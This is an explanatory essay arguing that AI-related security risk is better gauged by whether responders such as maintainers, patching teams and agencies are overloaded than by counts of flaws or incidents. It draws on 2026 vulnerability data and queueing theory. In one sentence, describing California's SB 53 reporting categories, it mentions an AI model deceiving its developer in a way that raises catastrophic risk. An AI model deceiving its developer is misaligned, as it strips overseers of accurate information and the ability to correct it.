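# Measuring AI risk by whether responders are overwhelmed, not by how many harmful events occur

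## What it means to measure risk by overload

Most measures of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) count events, such as attacks that used AI or flaws that AI tools found in software. Another kind of measure compares the work those events create with the work that responders can do. Responders are the people and systems that have to act, such as software maintainers, patching teams, incident response staff and the officials who read complaints. Risk is high when they receive more work than they can handle, however many events there are. This idea became more important in practice in 2026, when the year's total of publicly disclosed software flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026).

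Suppose two agencies each receive 300 reports of AI incidents a month. The first has enough staff to investigate 400 a month and answers everything within days. The second can investigate only 200, so after six months it has 600 unanswered reports. If it handles them in order of arrival, a new report will wait three months before anyone opens it. Someone comparing the agencies by the number of reports received would find no difference.

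The *event count*, the number of harmful or potentially harmful events in a period, is 300 a month at both agencies. The *arrival rate*, the number of items needing a response that reach a responder per unit of time, is also 300 a month at both. Outside invented examples like this one, the two figures often differ, because some events never produce a report and others produce dozens. *Response capacity* is the number of items a responder can handle properly per unit of time with the staff, tools and hours available. The *load ratio* is the work that arrives divided by the work the responder can do in the same time. It is 0.75 at the first agency and 1.5 at the second. When the ratio is 1 or above, the *backlog* of items received but not yet handled grows.

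The second agency can limit the damage by *triage*, sorting reports so that the most urgent are handled first, although this also takes staff time. It could also close all 300 reports by giving each one two-thirds of the time it needs. Its statistics would then show no backlog, but it would make more mistakes. Either way, the agency is in *saturation*, the state in which the load ratio is so near or above 1 that delays, errors or refusals rise sharply.

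Strain of this kind has begun to appear in real agencies. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or other credible sources attributed to the public's use of AI. They count a surge as flooding only if it substantially strains the service, so an increase that an agency can absorb does not qualify. Requests became more complex in 76 of the cases, and some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Requests became more numerous in only 50 cases. In the other 34, they grew more complex without a recorded rise in number, so a count of requests would miss the added strain. A load ratio therefore has to compare amounts of work, not just numbers of items. The strain so far is moderate, and the dataset cannot show how much of it AI caused, because it includes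 only cases that someone had publicly attributed to AI.

### From a flaw to an attack

Much of the evidence about AI and overload concerns software flaws, which pass through several groups of people before anyone fixes them. In a hypothetical case, a researcher uses an AI tool that reads source code to find a flaw in a free image-processing library that thousands of companies build into their products. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the volunteers who maintain the library.

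Reports first queue for confirmation, when a maintainer has to reproduce the fault and decide whether an attacker could use it. Rejecting a mistaken report can take as long as accepting a sound one. HackerOne, which passes flaw reports from researchers to software owners, received 46,947 of them in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, according to its co-founder Alex Rice in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. Roughly a quarter were valid. If that share is right, about 35,000 reports that month needed at least a look but led to no fix. The figures come from a vendor and cover only its platform.

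Once the maintainers confirm the flaw, it receives an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known software or hardware flaw its own number. The initial record may contain little detail. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, adds a severity score, the affected products and other information. A second queue can form at this stage, called enrichment, and a large one began forming in 2024. Companies whose scanning software relies on the added details may be slow to learn that the flaw affects them.

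Meanwhile the maintainers write a patch, which has to wait behind their other work and then pass tests. Once they publish it, each company must close the flaw in its own systems by finding where it runs the library, testing the new version against its products and installing it, often in a scheduled maintenance window. This work is called remediation, a term that also covers removing the exposed system. At this stage a single flaw joins the queue of work at thousands of companies at once, and one may fix it within a day while another leaves it open for a year.

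Attackers can join at any point. Some find the flaw before the defenders do, and others study the patch to work out what it repairs. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has evidence that attackers have used a flaw, it adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which patching teams use to decide which flaws to fix first.

Waiting matters because attackers may develop an exploit before defenders fix the flaw. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, defines a flaw's exposure window as the time remediation takes minus the time attackers need to develop a reliable exploit, or zero if the attackers are slower. If attackers need 30 days and a company needs 25, the window is zero. With the number of flaws unchanged, a 20-day wait in the company's queue opens a window of 15 days, and if AI then halves the attackers' time,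 the window grows to 30 days.

Each stage has its own arrival rate and capacity, and relieving one stage can overload the next. For example, an AI tool that confirmed reports quickly would clear the maintainers' backlog but add to the patching teams' queues. A load ratio therefore means little unless we know which responder it describes.

### A weak and a strong form of the proposal

The weak form of the proposal is that governments and companies should track overload alongside event counts. Its defenders would have to show that load provides information that event counts don't, meaning that responders with the same count but different load ratios later have different delays, errors or losses. They would also have to show that someone could collect the figures at a tolerable cost.

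Current rules on AI incidents leave room for such an addition because they start from single events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, require reports of discrete incidents, in most cases only after harm has occurred. The paper proposes that regulators also watch for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harms that have no clear beginning or end, such as psychological harm from chatbots. The trigger would still be a change in harm and would not take account of anyone's ability to respond. A Bank of England rule that the paper cites as a precedent is closer to a measure of overload, since it requires firms to set the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

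The strong form would replace counts with overload as the main measure, which requires the much stronger assumption that harm depends mainly on whether responders are saturated. A year with many attacks and spare capacity would have to be safer than a year with few attacks and overwhelmed teams. But an attack can do its damage before any responder hears of it, without raising the load ratio.

The measure also works only if a low load ratio indicates safety, and a low ratio can have other causes. In 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by making it harder to submit a request; Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address. Such steps lower the load ratio by turning people away. Similarly, a software patching team may have an empty queue because its organisation finds too few of its flaws. Patching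 alone is not enough in the mathematical model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), where the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws.

Even where a backlog causes harm, the two need not change in proportion. Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI multiplied the rate of discovery by eight. In the runs that also restricted how easily an intrusion could spread, doubling remediation capacity cut the average backlog by 61% but the compromised share of the network, weighted by each system's importance, by only 25%. The inputs are synthetic, so neither percentage is a guide to real networks, but the gap between them is a reason for caution about using backlog to measure harm.

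### Where the idea comes from

Emergency medicine already defines some events by overload. In *Mass Casualty Management in Emergency Units*, the World Health Organization (WHO) describes a mass casualty incident as a sudden surge of patients that overwhelms local medical resources, without specifying a number of casualties. Five badly injured people from one road crash can exceed what a remote clinic can treat, while a city with several large hospitals may need no special arrangements for them. Overload also changes the aim of care. An emergency unit normally seeks the best outcome for each patient, but in a mass casualty incident it has to identify and treat those most likely to benefit. Hospitals are also where researchers have most closely studied whether overload causes deaths.

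The equations come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) treat the open flaws in a piece of software as a queue, which a flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. They checked the model against more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that patching times have a heavy tail, meaning that some flaws stay open far longer than the rest. In their analysis, the rate of successful exploits can rise even if AI speeds up the arrival, patching and exploitation of flaws by the same factor, so AI's help to defenders may not cancel out its help to attackers. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) applies similar mathematics and criticizes risk assessments based on a snapshot of a system for assuming immediate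 patching, which leaves out the backlog.

Security operations teams, which watch an organisation's networks and sort the alerts, also have established practices for managing alert queues and response times.

Writers on AI risk have also discussed response capacity, though seldom as a ratio. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes incident response and resilience a pillar of risk management, on the grounds that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards. A review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers response capacity more fully for frontier AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and healthcare. In that review, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) examined 226 sources and divided the risk into five dimensions: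 new capabilities for attack and defence, routes of infiltration, spread between systems, loss of control, and response capacity. They argue that weak response capacity worsens the other four because it delays detection and containment. They also consider response capacity partly preventive, since an organisation with no inventory of its AI systems and no clear lines of authority is more exposed to infiltration.

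Thapa and colleagues coded only 35 sources under that fifth dimension, response capacity, compared with 157 under capabilities. They caution that these counts reflect what people have published, not how often anything happens. Their ten questions about response capacity cover topics such as expertise, tools, regulation and resource allocation, but none covers how much work arrives or how fast a team clears it. The closest thing to a measure of overload in the review is "detection-to-containment latency", the time from the start of an incident until someone has contained it, including the time to check the alert, escalate it and approve an action. Overload would lengthen that time, but so would bad software or slow approval by a manager.

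*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed assessing whole countries on indicators such as incident response, the supply of security professionals and the rate at which organisations adopt patches. These indicators describe capacity at one moment and leave out most of the demand on it. When the team tried the framework on Australia, it found it hard to judge whether the results were good enough, because it had no standard to compare them with. A load ratio would provide one, since a ratio above 1 means that work exceeds capacity.

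Faghani comes closest to arguing explicitly for the measure. The paper advises organisations not to judge AI's success in security only by the number of flaws found. It also defines a "triage load", a load ratio equal to the number of flaws needing action divided by the number that triage staff can process in the same time. In the model, triage quality is 1 when this load, L, is at most 1. Above that, it falls to 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)), where γ is an assumed sensitivity to overload. If γ is 1, a load of 2 halves the quality, and dangerous flaws start to wait behind trivial ones.

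However, Faghani recommends measures that include the number of confirmed flaws fixed and the reduction in exposure time, and does not present the triage load as the main one. Because the paper's advice uses the word "only", it argues for just the weak form. Nobody appears to have defended the strong form in print. Anyone arguing for either form has to draw on separate literatures, most of which address other questions.

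## What counts of harmful events show and hide

### How event-based estimates work

Analysts usually estimate risk by multiplying how often harmful events happen by how much damage they do. In December 2025, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the first systematic attempts to do this for AI misuse. The paper presents nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model estimates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying together the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

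Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage triples to $30 million.

The team first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two benchmarks, Cybench (problems from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (flaws in real software). For one of the nine models, nine security experts supplied these estimates in a Delphi study, in which they gave figures separately, discussed their disagreements and then revised their figures. Language models playing the part of experts provided estimates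 at larger scale, which a human expert checked for implausible values. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. No single factor explained the increase. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of success. The simulated experts predicted less added risk than the human ones, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that few data link actual harm to the use of AI, so there is also little to check the numbers against.

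The important assumption for choosing between counts and overload is that the last two factors, the chance of success and the damage per success, vary with AI's benchmark scores but not with how much work the defenders already have. In the example above, doubling the attempts while leaving everything else alone doubles the total damage to $20 million, because the second thousand attempts succeed as often as the first, even if the same few teams must deal with all of them. If the extra work slowed those teams so much that 3% of attempts succeeded and the average loss rose to $750,000, the total damage would be $45 million.

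An expert may well have had busy defenders in mind when giving an estimate, but the model doesn't represent that judgment separately, so it can't show how much damage extra staff would prevent. A modeller could correct this within the formula by letting an attack's chance of success and the damage it does rise with the backlog. However, the methodology paper doesn't claim to cover diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, and overload that carries over from one attack to the next is partly such a risk.

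### Flaws and attacks in 2026

Counts in 2026 depended heavily on what people counted and when they stopped. Sources differ even on when the year's CVEs passed 100,000. The security company VulnCheck put the date at 13 November, but the tracking site CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning, according to *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), a German news summary. The pace rose through the year, from 5,045 new CVEs in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

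Far fewer of these flaws are known to have been exploited, that is, used by attackers against real systems. Published figures for the growth in exploitation range from 10% to "almost 100%". Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, tracks additions to CISA's KEV catalogue, most recently in Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026). A technology news site made its own count of the same catalogue's entries for KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). VulnCheck keeps a broader catalogue, which Garrity analysed in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). Google counts the exploitation that its own analysts track, and Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages.

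| Source | What it counts | Period | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Flaws with first evidence of exploitation, by VulnCheck's catalogue | January to June 2026 (495) | Previous six months | +10% |
| Rosendahl | Additions to CISA's KEV catalogue | January to September 2026 | Same months of 2025 | +37% |
| KBY Technologies | Additions to CISA's KEV catalogue | 1 January to 27 November 2026 (324) | Same dates in 2025 (224) | +45% |
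| Mascellino | Exploited flaws tracked by Google | January to August 2026 (18 a month) | 2025 average (10.5 a month) | about +70% |

The "almost 100%" figure comes from a subheading above Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), in the trade publication ITPro. The article itself gives the same averages as Mascellino, so the correct figure for Google's count is about 70%.

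Much of the remaining difference between the sources comes from the dates they cover. KBY Technologies published its recount month by month, so its figures can be cut off at the same dates as the others. By the end of June, CISA had added 146 flaws, up 11% from 132 a year earlier. By the end of September, it had added 246, up 34% from 183 and close to the 37% increase that Talos found. From August to 27 November, CISA added 152 flaws, compared with 72 in the same months of 2025.

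Rosendahl's mid-October article used the gap between 105% growth in CVEs and 37% growth in KEV additions to argue that discovering a flaw is different from exploiting it. That remains true, since attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. But by late November the gap had narrowed, and additions since August had more than doubled. It is too early to tell whether attackers were catching up with the new flaws. CISA dates an entry by when it adds the flaw, not by when attacks began, so the count would also change if the agency added flaws faster or slower.

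Catalogues of exploited flaws can differ by more than a factor of three over the same period. Between January and June 2026, CISA added 146 flaws, the security company Flashpoint tracked 239, and VulnCheck found 495. A third of VulnCheck's entries concern content management systems, and many of those are plugins for the website software WordPress. VulnCheck also runs decoy servers, where it saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents its 239 as a 191% increase over CISA's list, but this compares two catalogues and doesn't measure growth over time. The report also puts CISA's figure at 82, far below the recount of 146.

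VulnCheck's much-quoted exploited share, about 1.4%, is the number of flaws first reported as exploited in a period divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. It isn't the chance that a new flaw will be exploited, because many of the exploited flaws are old. A third of the 2026 KEV additions in Rosendahl's data had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. Garrity traces a decline in the share from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, so it has been steady only since mid-2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, doesn't divide the two counts, on the grounds that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws but not the number of exploited ones.

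Even if the share stays steady, twice as many flaws need urgent attention when the total doubles. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025. If the 1,363 uses the same definition as the 495 for the first half of 2026, the monthly number more than doubled after June, a jump so large that the definitions may differ.

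The counts of CVEs and of KEV additions reflect the workloads of different people. The CVE total roughly tracks the arrival rate for those who have to read every record, while KEV additions are closer to the arrival rate for teams that patch only what attackers are using. At mid-year, Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) put the growth in CVEs at 49% and in KEV additions at 13%. A government that watched only the KEV catalogue would have concluded in July that little had changed and missed the much larger rise in records to read.

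### Why counts move when risk does not

The count of known flaws rises when people look harder for them. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) attributes most of the 2026 increase in published flaws (CVEs) to AI tools working through old code in widely used products. Many of those flaws had been there for years, and a determined attacker could have found them. Publishing them makes software safer if fixes arrive before attacks and more dangerous if they don't, but the CVE total rises by the same amount either way. Attackers had used three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September advisories.

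The stage at which someone counts can change the result by orders of magnitude. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software. By November 2026 the project had reported 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck could trace 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. A headline about the danger of AI-found flaws could use any of these numbers, but none of them measures the work of dealing with the flaws.

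Reporting rules affect counts as much as effort does. Garrity links part of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to a few security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale. Attackers may have exploited such plugins just as often before, but attacks on flaws without a CVE number could not be counted. Cloud service operators, by contrast, often fix a flaw that AI has found without requesting a number, as Markovic notes in reporting Google's research. The choice of search keywords also changes the count. Cisco Talos found 452 AI-related CVEs in the first half of 2026 through a keyword search, and adding the keyword "openclaw" brought in another 536.

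Simple totals also give every event the same weight, so a flaw used once against a single company counts as much as one used against thousands. Google's analysts rated 28 of the flaws exploited in 2025 as high-risk, and 75 of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026. That is a fourfold increase in the monthly rate, while all exploited flaws rose by about 70%. CISA's list shows the opposite pattern. CISA marked 28 of the 2026 additions as used in ransomware campaigns, compared with 29 a year earlier, even though the list grew by 45%.

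Weighting by severity is of limited help. The standard severity score, CVSS, rates how bad a flaw could be on a scale from 0 to 10, regardless of how likely anyone is to exploit it. About 3,700 flaws in the Talos mid-year data scored 9 or more. EPSS, a system that forecasts the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, gave 95% of them a probability below 5%. A team that worked through the severe flaws in order of score would spend most of its time on flaws that attackers were unlikely to exploit.

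Counts also leave out how much time responders have. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A team facing the same number of exploited flaws in both years would have had a third less time to deal with a typical one.

Overload can distort the counts. Before a flaw enters an exploitation catalogue, someone has to investigate an attack, identify the flaw and report it. Investigators with too many cases may restore the damaged systems and move on without finding out how the attackers got in. The number of confirmed events could then level off, or even fall, when responders are most overloaded.

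### Incident databases and reporting laws

AI incident databases have similar problems and fewer technical records to draw on. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage and reader submissions, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both depend on press attention, so an increase in recorded incidents may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest among journalists. One incident can be a single wrongful arrest or a fraud with thousands of victims. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often, and they don't systematically record responders' workload.

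Legal duties to report should produce more consistent data, because companies must report incidents whether or not newspapers are interested. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting.

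California's reporting threshold is high. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, although one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The count will probably be small, and thousands of lesser incidents could occur in a year with no reports. The count would also miss the gradual harms that Gomez and colleagues want regulators to watch.

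Neither law requires developers to report how many incidents they can handle at once. An SB 53 report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53 comes closest in its rules on safety frameworks, which require large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company can meet that requirement by describing a procedure, without disclosing how many people carry it out, how many cases are open or how long a case takes to close. Regulators could easily add those questions to the existing forms, but the answers would cover only the developers, and much of the work after an AI-assisted attack falls on its victims.

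### The case for counts

Despite these faults, counts are easier for outsiders to check than a load ratio would be. CISA publishes its catalogue as a data file, and two organisations that counted the same nine months found increases of 34% and 37%. Nobody outside a company can recount its response capacity, because that figure depends on staffing records, how long each task takes and what the company regards as handling an item properly. A company that wanted to appear safe could inflate the figure by assuming that its staff work fast.

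Counts also allow comparisons over long periods and between industries. The SaferAI methodology paper cites US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The standard does not depend on how busy the rescue services are, because its purpose is to prevent crashes. A measure based only on overload would improve if an airport hired more ambulance crews, even if the aircraft were no safer.

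A numerical forecast of events can also be publicly shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and reported yearly losses barely change, its makers have to explain why. Murray, Barrett and colleagues consider this a main benefit of putting numbers on risk. Forecasts of overload could be tested the same way, but only if organisations first agreed to publish their backlogs.

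The argument for counts is strongest for confirmed exploitation. Every KEV entry represents at least one real attack, whereas a queue of 10,000 unexamined flaws may contain very few that attackers will ever use. In this respect, a count of exploited flaws is closer to harm than a measure of overload based on all CVEs. It can also give warning without any information about defenders. Anyone who downloaded the KEV file could see that CISA's additions doubled in the autumn of 2026.

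CISA's catalogue of flaws also doesn't show whether defenders were able to cope. CISA added 42 flaws between 1 and 27 November 2026, up from 10 in the same days of 2025. A directive it issued in June gives US federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and in those cases also requires them to check whether attackers have already broken in. The catalogue doesn't record how many of the 42 flaws affect a given agency's systems, how long each fix and check takes, or how many hours the agency's staff have.

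## The arithmetic of overload

Delay rises disproportionately as a team's workload nears its capacity. A team with plenty of spare time can absorb a large increase in arriving items with little added delay, but a small increase can multiply the waiting time at a team that is nearly full. This follows from basic queueing theory and takes little more than school algebra to show.

### Delay as a team fills up

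In a queue that is stable over the long run, the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item stays open. If 90 reports arrive a week and each stays open for a tenth of a week, nine are open on average. This theorem, known as Little's law, holds regardless of the order in which items are handled or how irregularly they arrive. Anyone who knows two of the three figures can calculate the third.

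Predicting the delay itself takes more assumptions. In the simplest model, reports arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the team handles one at a time in order of arrival. Handling times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. They average 1/μ, where μ is the team's response capacity. A new report finds N others open on average. The team needs 1/μ for each of them and another 1/μ for the new one, so the average time from arrival to completion is W = (N + 1)/μ. Little's law gives N = λW, and combining the two equations gives

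W = 1/(μ − λ).

Delay therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. For a team that can close 100 reports a week, the results are:

| Arrivals per week | Load ratio | Average time per report | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 weeks | 4 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.1 weeks | 9 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 week | 99 |

Increasing arrivals from 80 to 90 doubles the delay, and increasing them from 90 to 99 makes it ten times longer, although the number of reports rises by only 10%.

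These are long-run averages, and a queue that is almost full takes a long time to reach them. The time scale for this queue is 1/(√μ − √λ)², which is about four weeks at 90 arrivals a week and about 400 weeks at 99. If arrivals rose to 99 a week, delays would rise gradually over years, with large random swings. The load ratio would show the change much sooner, but only if someone had measured capacity precisely. If the team could really handle 95 reports a week instead of 100, an apparent load ratio of 0.95 would actually be 1.

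### When arrivals exceed capacity

The formula no longer applies at a load ratio of 1 or more, because the queue never settles. The backlog grows each week by arrivals minus capacity. Suppose the same team receives 150 reports a week for eight weeks. It falls behind by 50 a week and ends the surge with 400 reports waiting. When arrivals return to 90 a week, the team can handle only ten old reports a week, so clearing the backlog takes 40 weeks. A team that normally runs close to capacity recovers slowly because the drain time is the backlog divided by the spare capacity after the surge.

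A report that arrives at the peak waits four weeks. The surge delays the 4,800 reports that arrive over the whole 48 weeks by an average of two weeks, and most of that delay falls after the surge has ended. The annual event count would rise by only about 10%, from 4,680 to 5,160.

Temporary staff who started after the peak and closed 20 extra reports a week would cut the time needed to clear the backlog from 40 weeks to about 13. If they also worked through the surge, the backlog would peak at 240 reports and clear eight weeks later.

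Many software projects appear to run constantly at or above a load ratio of 1. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined 2,000 tickets from Apache open-source projects and 2,000 from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The tickets cover all kinds of software problems, not only security flaws. About 94% of the Apache tickets and nearly all the Mozilla ones joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people completed it. Tickets in these queues took about three times as long to resolve as those in shrinking queues.

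However, a ratio above 1 in a public tracker does not always mean that responders are overwhelmed. Volunteers leave open many tickets that they don't intend to act on, and Stucke found that tickets untouched for at least a year made both backlogs about 1.8 times as large. The best evidence that the ratio matters comes from two Apache projects whose queues went from growing to shrinking. The median time for critical tickets fell from 47 to 15 days in one and from 277 to 71 days in the other. Two projects are too few to show that the lower load caused the improvement.

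### Variability and help from AI

Irregular work makes queues longer even if the load ratio stays the same. Kingman's formula, an approximation that works best near full load, gives the average wait before work starts as

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × average handling time.

Here ρ is the load ratio, c_a measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and c_s measures how much handling times vary. Both c_a and c_s are standard deviations divided by their means. In the 100-report example both equal 1, so at 90 arrivals a week the average wait is 0.09 weeks, plus 0.01 weeks of handling. If every report took the same time to handle, the wait would halve to 0.045 weeks. If reports came in bursts and a few were very hard, so that c_a² and c_s² were both 4, the wait would be 0.36 weeks.

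Handling times in software can vary enormously. The mean resolution time of Stucke's Apache tickets was 10.7 times the median, and a few of the longest cases were so extreme that they could dominate any estimate of the variance. A forecast of average delay for such a queue may be a poor guide to how long a typical ticket waits.

Variability also complicates the use of AI to help responders. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that can do each task by hand in about an hour or review an AI draft in half an hour. In 15% of cases the review misses an error that later requires rework, which raises the average time with AI to 0.85 hours. That is still faster than working by hand, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. With their figures, AI lengthens the average wait from 0.83 to 1.00 hours when 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, but shortens it from 4.95 to 3.11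 hours when 0.9 arrive. The break-even point is about 0.76 tasks per hour, so in this model AI reduces waits only when the team is already busy.

The paper also calculates how much work must go through AI to stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing. Suppose a team can close 100 reports a week but receives 110, and AI-assisted reports take 85% of the usual time, including rework. The team must use AI on at least about 61% of the reports to keep up. At 150 reports a week, even using AI on all of them is not enough, because they would still take as much time as 127.5 unassisted reports.

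### Team size and who can do the work

The formulas so far treat a team as one fast worker. Erlang C, a formula from telephone engineering, covers several people who each handle one item at a time, and gives the chance that all of them are busy when a new item arrives. Suppose ten people can each close ten reports a week and 90 reports arrive a week, so the load ratio is 0.9 whether they keep separate queues or share one. If each person has a separate queue and receives nine reports a week, reports wait 0.9 weeks on average. If all ten share one queue, the chance that everyone is busy when a report arrives is 67%, and the average wait is 0.07 weeks.

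Delay still rises steeply in a shared queue, but at a higher load. With 99 arrivals a week, the average wait there reaches 0.96 weeks. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1−ρ) scaling* (2017) gives proven upper limits for such queues, and these also grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load ratio. Large teams can run safely at higher loads than small ones, so no single load ratio marks saturation for every team, and a rule of thumb such as the 85% limit for hospital bed occupancy cannot suit every ward.

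Sharing also requires people who can do each other's work. Stucke estimated how much critical work software project owners could handle if each reserved a quarter of their capacity for it, and whether they could borrow help from people who had worked on related projects. At Qt, which makes tools for building user interfaces, borrowing help raised the share of critical tickets owners could handle from 12.8% to 98.1%. At the database maker MariaDB, every owner had a suitable helper, but the helpers were busy too, and the share stayed at 14.2%. Among the Apache projects, three-quarters of owners had no suitable helper, and borrowing added less than four percentage points. A load ratio for a whole organisation could look safe while the only people able to fix a particular product were far behind.

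### Triage

Triage can protect urgent work even in an overloaded queue. Suppose one report in nine is urgent, and the team always finishes the report in hand, then takes any urgent ones first. With 90 arrivals a week, the standard formula for priority queues gives an average wait of 0.01 weeks for urgent reports and 0.1 weeks for the rest. With 99 arrivals, urgent reports wait 0.011 weeks and the rest wait 1.1 weeks. At 150 arrivals, the ordinary backlog grows without limit, but urgent reports still wait only about 0.012 weeks.

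Triage weakens the link between overload and harm. If it is accurate and takes little time, a team with a load ratio of 1.5 may still handle everything dangerous on time. The load ratio for urgent work would then be more informative than the ratio for all work. But triage does take time, and priority labels help only if people act on them. Stucke tested how well these labels distinguished tickets that people resolved quickly from those they resolved slowly, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.505 for Apache, 0.643 for Mozilla and 0.785 for security fixes at the software company Red Hat, where the process is more formal. In a replay of past tickets, handling the most severe first cut the time that critical ones stayed open by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla, with no extra capacity.

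An organisation can also reserve staff for critical work, but reserving too few may be worse than reserving none. In Stucke's model of the Apache queues, reserving 19.7% of capacity gives the critical lane a load ratio of 0.9, and critical tickets take 640 days on average, compared with 265 in the actual records. Reserving 25.4% lowers the ratio to 0.7 and the average to 137.5 days, and reserving 35.5% lowers them to 0.5 and 46.7 days. The model treats all the reserved staff as one fast worker, so at the largest reservation a ticket that normally takes 123 days to handle takes only about eight. A whole department can seldom work on one ticket at once, so the steep improvement is more believable than the exact numbers of days.

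### People who give up

A backlog can also stop growing because people leave it. Suppose a team receives 150 requests a week and can close 100, and people give up after waiting four weeks on average. The backlog grows until 200 people are waiting, at which point 50 give up each week. A manager would then see a stable backlog, even though a third of requests never get an answer.

Some of those people may ask again. If half do, the team receives 200 submissions a week from 150 original requests, and the backlog settles at 400. Submissions have risen by a third with no increase in the underlying problems. If people instead stop reporting because they expect no reply, both the number of submissions and the load ratio fall while the problems continue. Bartolucci and Vivo note that waiting can shorten or lengthen a queue in these ways, but they leave the effect out of their equations.

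### Faghani's model of faster discovery

Faghani's model applies this arithmetic to a network in which AI finds flaws faster than people did. For each system, the backlog B of known flaws changes at the rate

dB/dt = a − min(B, μ),

where a is the arrival rate of flaws that need action and μ is the capacity to fix them. The arrival rate is a = θkαAqU. U is the number of undiscovered flaws, αAq is the rate at which people find each one without AI, k is the factor by which AI speeds up discovery, and θ is the share of findings that need action. The backlog starts to grow when k passes the critical acceleration factor, μ/(θαAqU), which is simply capacity divided by the arrival rate without AI. A team that can fix 100 flaws a month and used to receive 40 can cope until AI makes discovery 2.5 times faster.

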